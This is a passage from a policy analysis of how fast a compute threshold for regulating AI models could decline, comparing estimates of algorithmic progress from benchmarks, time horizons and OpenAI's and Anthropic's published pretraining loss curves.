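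Results vary widely in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to compare how many samples (observed steps in a game or simulation) algorithms needed to reach a fixed score. The number needed halved every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On simulated movement tasks, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received the exact state of the simulation, and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

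A law can't use these rates for a compute threshold, because researchers can save samples by spending more compute on each one. In one case Dorner cites, retuning an existing algorithm made it more than ten times as sample-efficient, but compute per sample rose by a factor of 32, so total compute would have gone up.

The Atari results are relevant to the choice of performance level. The halving time was 11 months for matching DQN, the 2015 baseline, and 18 months for matching C51, a stronger algorithm from 2017. The C51 trend fits the data poorly because the record changed only once in three years, but the slower rate at the higher performance level is the reverse of Erdil and Besiroglu's result. A legislature therefore can't assume that a harder test always gives a faster rate.

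Dorner also points out that such trends can't continue for long. On one movement task, the fitted trend implies that within six and a half years an algorithm would need only one sample, which is almost certainly impossible. A formula for a declining threshold also extends a past trend indefinitely unless the law gives it an end date or a floor.

### Biological sequence models

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences. If a future law revived that threshold and lowered it over time, it would need a rate of algorithmic progress for biological models, and none appears to have been published.

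The existing growth figures for biological sequence models measure how fast developers increased training compute, not how much less compute they needed for the same result. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that training compute had grown by 8 to 10 times a year over six years. In a later and larger dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a slowdown.

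The closest thing to an efficiency estimate comes from AMPLIFY, a protein model from the Quebec research institute Mila and the drug company Amgen. Mila's *Is Bigger Always Better?* reports that AMPLIFY is competitive with Meta's ESM-2, and better on some tasks, despite being trained with 17 times less compute. The models came out about two years apart, which would imply a halving time of around six months. But this estimate relies on one pair of models, and AMPLIFY's developers set out to make their model efficient.

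ESM-2 may also have been easy to improve on. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a model with 35 million parameters that predicted protein sequences about as well as two much larger models, ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters and another with 100 billion. If the older models were far larger than they needed to be, part of AMPLIFY's saving comes from correcting that mistake, which developers can do only once.

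Compute also predicts some abilities of biological models better than others. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (2025) reports that larger models can become worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein. However, *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that, in laboratory tests, larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of families. A halving time for biology would therefore depend heavily on the task. Typical compute use also varies within the field. Epoch AI finds that top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

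Borrowing a rate from another field would change how quickly the threshold falls. A threshold of 10^23 would fall to 10^22 after about 30 months with a nine-month halving time, and after about 53 months with a 16-month one. When Epoch AI reviewed the order, more than a dozen existing models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

### One rate or several

One argument for a single rate is that domains share techniques. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of their 44-fold gain to methods that are "relatively task-agnostic", such as ways of stabilizing training and connecting a network's layers. Biological models use the transformer architecture from language models. Estimates for images and language are also close when researchers use similar methods. Fitted equations give a halving time for compute of about nine months for images and eight for language. Tracking the compute needed for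 a fixed score gives 16 months for images and, in Ho and colleagues' revised study, about 12 and 17 for language. In these two fields, the estimate depends more on the method than on the domain.

Some researchers already use a single rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one range for algorithmic efficiency, 2 to 6 times a year, close to the one in Ho and colleagues' preprint. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) averages four estimates to study whether AI could accelerate its own development. He gives half the weight to the price of running models and splits the rest equally among language-model pretraining, image classification and an estimate that excludes gains that depend on scale. The average corresponds to a halving time of about nine months. Replacing the nine-month figure for image classification with 16 months would lengthen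 the average halving time only to about ten months. This small change doesn't show that the estimates agree, and Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, so their results may not apply to neglected ones. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms across computer science, in which around half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Applying one rate to every field could lower the threshold much too quickly where progress is slow.

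But separate rates require a rule for deciding which one applies to a model, and many models don't fit into one domain. Suppose a law starts at 10^26 FLOP and uses an eight-month halving time for language models and a 16-month one for image models. Two years later, the thresholds are 1.25 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained on both text and images with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is covered only if it counts as a language model. Its developer could add images to the training data to get the higher threshold. The law would also need a way to compare quantities of images and text.

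The 2023 order had this problem with biological data. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations partly on biological data. The lower threshold probably didn't cover it because most of its data was text. A model trained with 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens could include every known protein sequence (roughly 1.4 trillion tokens) and still not be "primarily" biological. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also warns that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the percentage of biological data. A law could avoid this by counting the compute spent on biological data, whatever its share. In Epoch AI's example, that would be about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, well above the order's lower threshold.

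A single rate is better for models that handle text and images. The evidence for a real difference between the two fields is weak, and separate rates would reward developers for changing how a model is classified. Biology is different because it already has a lower starting threshold and nobody has measured a trend there. A legislature that wanted a biological threshold could keep it fixed and have a regulator review it periodically until someone measures a trend.

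## Estimates based on benchmark scores of recent models

The eight-month estimate for language models is based on data up to 2023 and on how well models predict text. Several analyses from late 2025 use newer models and measure capability by benchmark scores. Their main estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3.5 times a year, a halving time of almost seven months, to 60 times a year, a halving time of two months.

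### Two methods

Epoch AI calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a capability level and fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. Hernandez and Brown did much the same for image classifiers, but they could retrain the models themselves. Retraining large language models would cost far too much, so researchers rely on published scores and estimates of training compute.

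The other method, which Epoch AI calls "fancy statistics", uses data from many models at once to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time. The eight-month estimate came from this method. It uses more data, but its estimates can be badly wrong if the equation is wrong.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Both methods need a measure of capability that works for weak and strong models alike. The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is meant to provide one. It is based on the equation

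score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They can compare two models with no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on the benchmarks of both. The units are arbitrary, so they gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

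The equation includes neither release dates nor training compute, so the scale doesn't depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves. But it reduces each model to one number. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Lawmakers targeting one dangerous ability couldn't assume that overall capability tracks it.

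### From the scale to a rate

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and the term b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k is the hard part, because compute and methods have improved together. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models within families that a developer had trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. This improves on the eight-month estimate, since differences in skill between developers can't distort a comparison within one family. However, they had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each.

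The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The annual factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which gives a halving time of 4.6 months.

Because k is the denominator of the exponent, small differences in k change the estimated rate a lot. The first two Llama families have k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which give rates of about 5× and 4× per year. Llama 3.1 has a value of 0.12, which gives about 20× per year. Including the statistical uncertainty for each family, the range is 1× to 50× per year. A rate of 1× means no progress, and a rate of 50× would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^24 in a year. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others, but they couldn't explain it and had no strong reason to exclude it.

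### Other results from the same data

They also tried several other approaches. The last two columns show each central figure converted into a halving time and applied to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Approach | Annual factor (range) | Halving time | Threshold after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Trend in the models with the highest b, not the highest capability | 9 (3 to 40) | 3.8 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
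| Distilled models included | 5 (2 to 40) | 5.2 months | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| k from all models, trend in the most capable | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| k from all models, trend in those with the highest b | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.8) | 6.6 months | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Least compute at a fixed capability | 10 (2 to 400) | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Single regression on compute and date | 20 (7 to 40) | 2.8 months | 5.0 × 10^24 |

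Ho and colleagues consider the figure of 3.5 biased, although its range, by far the narrowest, might make it attractive to a legislature. They got it by comparing capability with compute across all models, without separating old from new. The resulting k, 0.22, includes some of the benefit of better methods, so it is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

The single regression in the last row does account for release dates, and it implies a k of only about 0.12. But it can't reliably separate the effects of compute from those of better methods. So researchers can get estimates of 2.7 or 20 times a year from much the same models, depending on how they estimate one constant. Ho and colleagues prefer the estimate based on model families and treat the others as rough checks.

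All of these figures also average over a period in which progress may have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. Epoch AI reports a similar change on its own index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Neither comparison gives a rate of algorithmic progress, because part of the increase could come from more compute.

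### Faster estimates from tracing the least compute

The highest main figures come from an analysis that Aaron Scher published in December 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its review. Scher used only the "lines on a graph" method, on models released from 2023 to 2025, and measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. At the median capability level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, a halving time of about three months. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was close to 60-fold a year, a halving time of about two months. Scher's best guess, which also takes other research into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

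Ho and colleagues put their own version of this method in an appendix because they had little data for it and considered it unreliable. Scher objects that their main result depends even more on a small sample, since its crucial constant comes from 12 Llama models. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the simpler method reliable. Each of Scher's lines is based on at most eight record-setting models, and some on only two or three.

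### An estimate from the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this trend to work out a rate of algorithmic progress.

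They assume that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that a 1% increase in effective compute raises it by γ%. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and greater efficiency, so

growth in efficiency = (growth in time horizon ÷ γ) − growth in training compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454. A doubling time of seven months is a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year, so effective compute must have grown at a rate of 1.19/0.454, or 2.62. If training compute grew fourfold a year, which is a continuous rate of 1.39, then efficiency grew at 1.23, or by a factor of 3.4 a year. Whitfill and colleagues matched METR's results with compute estimates for individual models and got a rate of 1.265, or a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI rounds these figures to a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 40.

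This estimate improves on the eight-month one by covering practical tasks and including at least some of the gains from post-training. But γ comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the researchers inferred most of those models' time horizons from benchmark scores. The result is also sensitive to γ. In the rounded calculation above, lowering γ from 0.454 to 0.40 raises the rate from 3.4 to almost 5 times a year. The largest models might have a lower γ, because the gains from compute seem to level off at the highest levels of compute in the data.

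Whitfill and colleagues point out that their figure closely matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. For the same two families, the Rosetta Stone study used a different measure of capability and estimated about 20 times a year from Llama 3.1 and 8 from Qwen 2.5. Part of the gap may arise because Meta used the same dataset for every size of Llama 3, so the larger versions didn't make the best use of their extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, but the Rosetta Stone study did not.

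### Catch-up and frontier progress

Some of the disagreement arises because "algorithmic progress" can mean two things. Catch-up progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability achievable with a given amount of training compute.

Tracking the least compute used to reach a fixed score measures catch-up progress directly. For frontier progress, Ho and colleagues compared models that used about the same amount of compute but came out at different times. The best capability at a given amount of compute rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. Their main equation gives about 0.3. Since the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year overall, these figures suggest more than half of the improvement didn't require more training compute.

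Catch-up progress can be much faster for several reasons. Once a leading model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs. They also know that the capability is achievable, and they may know roughly how the first developer achieved it. The first developer may also have relied on mediocre methods and a lot of computation, in which case followers can easily reach the same capability with less compute.

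Distillation is the clearest example of the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Epoch AI describes a developer that has trained models only up to 10^25 FLOP. Distillation could let the developer reproduce its best model's capabilities with much less compute, but wouldn't let it train a more capable model with 10^25 FLOP. The result would be large catch-up progress but no frontier progress.

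The equation C = k × ln F + b can't represent such a case, because a rise in b both lowers the compute needed for every capability and raises the capability available at every amount of compute. A statistical estimate of this type therefore assumes a fixed relationship between the two kinds of progress, so a legislature can't use it to find out how much they differ.

A declining threshold meant to track a fixed capability needs a rate of catch-up progress, even if the frontier is advancing more slowly.

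### Small samples and missing compute figures

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless researcher could convert this into an annual rate of 5^12, or about 240 million. The gap reflects a difference in how efficiently the two companies trained their models, not a fivefold improvement in the methods available to developers that month.

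The same problem affects whole trend lines. At one capability level in Scher's data, the compute needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year because the first model to reach that level, Grok 3, used an unusually large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Scher responded to this objection by removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and repeating the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. So these two models don't explain the high estimates, although the median is the safer figure. Epoch AI also prefers the median, but says that such extreme results somewhat undermine its trust in the method.

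Missing compute figures cause errors that are harder to see. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If so, the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply. Errors in the available figures also bias the estimate, because the researcher looks for the model with the least compute at each level, and a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to be chosen. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year until Scher corrected the figures for a few models.

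The overestimates of Claude models' compute that Kaplan mentions can make progress look too slow or too fast. If a Claude model is the first to reach a level of performance, overstating its compute makes later progress look faster than it was.

A law could guard against the worst of these errors by requiring that estimates use only capability levels with several models and at least a year between the first and the last. Few levels would qualify with the data now available.

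### Distillation and training data aimed at benchmarks

Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the model itself. If its developer distilled it from a larger model, or trained it on text that a larger model wrote, they leave out the larger model's compute. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a small one that learns to match it. The small model appears to need 33 times less compute, but there is no saving if the large model's compute is counted too.

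Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main result for this reason, though including them only lowered the rate from 6 to 5 times a year. This comparison doesn't settle how much distillation affects the estimate, because developers often don't disclose it. For example, Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. They also couldn't tell how much synthetic data most of the recent models had used.

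Scher thinks estimates of catch-up progress should include distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones and the resulting reductions in compute are real. This is right for a follower that can use someone else's model, but less convincing for a developer that must first train the large model itself or cannot get access to a suitable one. The choice also has to match what the law counts. The EU's cumulative total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, so a rate that ignores that compute could lower the threshold too quickly.

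Developers can use training data to tune models to benchmarks. Epoch AI describes a shift from largely unfiltered web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data, which developers target at the tasks they want models to do well.

To test whether such tuning had inflated scores, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported results with those on which none had. Public reporting gave developers a reason to optimize for the first group. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on that group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

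A gap of 0.12 units is small compared with a year's progress in capability, but with k at 0.168 it corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If scores had become inflated by that much over two years, the true rate of progress would be a factor of about 4 a year instead of 6. The test also can't detect training that raises scores on both groups of benchmarks without making models more useful. In response to the general objection, Epoch AI says that models do generalize to some extent beyond the tests, so people should be only slightly more skeptical of fast progress.

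### Why falling prices don't supply a rate

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, but price trends don't measure training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of this to competition and cheaper hardware, which leaves about 3 times a year for better algorithms. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the total fall at 13 times a year. The fall was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75 times a year, and slowed to 4.7 times a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Even the 3 times a year attributed to algorithms describes the compute needed to run a model.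 Tadepalli uses price data to estimate this because he wants to know how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could run. Training compute can rise while the compute needed to run a model falls, for example when a developer trains a small model on far more data than usual. If a law used the fall in price as its rate, its threshold would drop even when developers needed as much training compute as before.

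## The pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The benchmark-based estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute and on tests that developers can train for. Developers have better records of their own progress, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of pretraining loss going back several years. The curves cover leading models up to 2026, whereas the eight-month estimate stops at 2023 and covers mostly small models. Converting these curves into a rate of algorithmic progress requires each model's training compute and a scaling law for the text the company used to measure loss.

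### What the companies measured

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's curve on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The curve shows log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average error over all the tokens in the test text.

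The curve covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, according to Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI tested the base models, before any training beyond pretraining, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI has since reached values below 0.8. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely next tokens, and 0.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2.

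Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own curve, in the same article in which Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, including Mythos Preview.

The two curves can't show which company has the better base model, because each company measures loss on its own code, and a lower loss may only mean that its code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Slopes can mislead too, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss more on one text than on another. It is safest to compare when each curve bends and how sharply.

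### The acceleration in OpenAI's curve

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding its newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how they fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

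The slow period is as surprising as the fast one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, blog post, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then recovered. gw (2026) calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" in a LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing capacity that it had been unable to put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim that this explanation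 is definitely true.

Anthropic's curve somewhat supports this account. If the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve came mainly from faster research across the industry, Anthropic's curve should have a similar one. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

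The right estimate for a declining threshold depends on which explanation is correct. If OpenAI released a two-year backlog of improvements in 2026, the pace since February will not last, and the average since late 2022 is a better guide. At METR's rates, log-perplexity would have fallen by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 over the following nine months. That averages just under 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent pace. If research itself has become faster, which evidence outside the loss data also supports, the recent pace is the better guide. With less than a year of data after the bend, a legislature can't tell which explanation is right.

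### From loss to a halving time

Suppose a regulator wanted to convert the recent pace into a halving time anyway. The first step is to translate the fall in loss into growth in effective compute, using a scaling law. A simple one is

L = E + K/C^p

Here L is the loss, C is effective compute and E is the irreducible loss, or floor. The constant p describes how quickly the loss approaches the floor, and K cancels out. If loss falls from L_0 to L_1 in a year, then

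growth in effective compute = ((L_0 − E) / (L_1 − E))^(1/p)

The second step is to remove the part of this growth that came from using more training compute:

annual factor = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in training compute

The annual factor then converts to a halving time as before.

This illustration uses METR's slope of 0.156 a year and a starting loss of 0.90. The other numbers are invented. If the floor E is 0.5 and p is 0.15, the distance to the floor shrinks over the year from 0.400 to 0.244, a ratio of 1.64. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.64 to the power 1/0.15, or about 27. If OpenAI used four times as much training compute at the end of the year as at the start, the remaining factor is 27/4, or about 6.7, and the halving time is 4.4 months. If it used ten times as much, the remaining factor is 2.7 and the halving time is 8.4 months.

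The result also depends heavily on the floor:

| Assumed floor E | Growth in effective compute in a year | Halving time if training compute grew 4 times | Halving time if training compute grew 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 times | 13.4 months | None: efficiency fell |
| 0.5 | 27 times | 4.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 0.6 | 133 times | 2.4 months | 3.2 months |

All six results come from the same fall in loss. The closer the floor is to the current loss, the more compute each further reduction is equivalent to, and nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among four difficulties with using perplexity.

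The slow period shows how misleading the calculation can be when the compute figures are wrong. With the middle floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 in a year means that effective compute grew only about 1.5 times. If training compute had grown fourfold over that year, efficiency would have dropped to little more than a third of its earlier level. Such a drop is unlikely. OpenAI probably wasn't putting much more compute into its base models, as gw suggests. It may also have chosen smaller models that cost less to run, and a model smaller than the best size for its compute has a higher loss than the scaling law predicts.

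A real estimate would therefore need the pretraining compute of every model on the curve. Raschka's request for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis would, if met, provide this. The estimate would also need several models that OpenAI trained with identical methods and data but different amounts of compute. Researchers could use their losses on the held-out code to estimate E and p. Developers routinely train such series to plan large runs, so the main obstacle is confidentiality.

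### Loss compared with benchmark scores

Kaplan's first objection to limits based on loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but hardly changed the loss. He compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the OpenAI models that oaoage lists from his article:

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
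|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss, which is about a month's progress at the pace before 2026, but by 22 points on the index. Epoch AI measured a rate of 14 points a year on its own index since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 22 points is about a year and a half of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

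Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The problem is weaker among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki prefers loss because he thinks AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his view, later training makes that intelligence usable, so one should track the quality of the predictor. He says a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

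The connection is easier to see in hindsight than to predict. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. o3 and GPT-4o show that two models at the same level can have very different capabilities once training is finished. Pachocki acknowledges both limitations in his list of difficulties, which includes advances outside pretraining and the gap between perplexity and evaluations that people can act on.

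Loss does have an important practical advantage over benchmarks, because it can still distinguish between models as they improve. Lorica notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The same held-out text can distinguish GPT-3.5 from a model released four years later. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

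The two measures also differ on when progress sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's loss began falling sharply in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. In a research note of December 5, summarized by Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason. They think models differ not only in prediction but also in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Progress in this second ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes.

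Under this hypothesis, OpenAI improved mainly through reasoning in 2024 and 2025, so scores rose but loss didn't fall. In 2026, it improved mainly through better base models, so loss fell quickly while scores kept rising at about the same pace. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and METR describes notes like this one as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports. A simpler possibility is that the indexes lag behind improvements in the best models because the hardest available benchmarks are too easy or too few.

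Treating the 2024 acceleration as an effect of reasoning has some independent support. A recent comment in the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) breaks the Epoch index down by company. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second break shouldn't simply be the gains from reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic.

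The disagreement means that a threshold declining at a rate based only on loss could fall too slowly or too quickly. In 2024 and 2025 it would have fallen too slowly, since developers were making models much more capable in ways that loss doesn't measure. Since February 2026, it may have fallen too quickly for a law meant to cover overall capability. A benchmark index reflects both sources of improvement, so it is closer to what such a law is meant to track. Loss is more useful as a second measure. If the two diverge for a year or more, a regulator has a reason to investigate before the threshold falls further.

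### Tokenizers, test text and manipulation

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the reported loss through their choice of training data and test format. Some of these effects can occur even when developers don't intend to mislead.

Loss, or log-perplexity, is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, warns that two equally capable models can have very different losses if their tokenizers have vocabularies of different sizes. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 225 and its tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.90. If another tokenizer's tokens are 10% longer, the same passage has about 227 tokens, and a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 0.99. That difference is slightly larger than the whole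 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the curve may not correct for this. If the curve doesn't, and the new tokens are longer, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 is an artifact. The tokenizer change could not explain the bend in 2026, because it happened almost two years earlier. The standard correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes or characters in the text, which don't depend on the tokenizer.

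The held-out text is another weakness. OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible. Because every model was tested on the same text, an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the figures together and leave the shape mostly intact. The greater risk is that the sample represents one narrow kind of text. Developers keep adjusting how much code they include in the training data, which Raschka mentions as one source of future gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it is no better at anything else.

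In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they judged that loss on one fixed text would not be a fair comparison when the training data differed. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If data also matters this much at the frontier, this problem with loss affects the main source of progress in pretraining.

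A broader test would help a regulator see whether a model had improved generally or only on code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the common practice of measuring perplexity on one undivided body of text and introduces a benchmark that covers 546 domains.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues argue that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 of ordinary text contained a Z and the model gave each such token a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.10, enough to hide several years of progress at the pre-2026 pace. The developer would lose almost nothing of practical value. This trick would be easy to spot, but a company could spread the same effect over many rare words or odd formatting.

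If a law based the threshold's rate of decline on reported losses, every company near the threshold would have a reason to make its recent models look worse at prediction, because higher losses would imply slower algorithmic progress and the threshold would fall more slowly. An independent body could reduce this problem by testing each base model itself on a secret text and reporting the loss per byte. Developers would have to give that body access to unreleased base models, since they usually release only the post-trained versions. Because OpenAI's current test uses private code, the test material is unlikely to appear in anyone else's training data, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement.

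### Voluntary limits instead of a compute schedule

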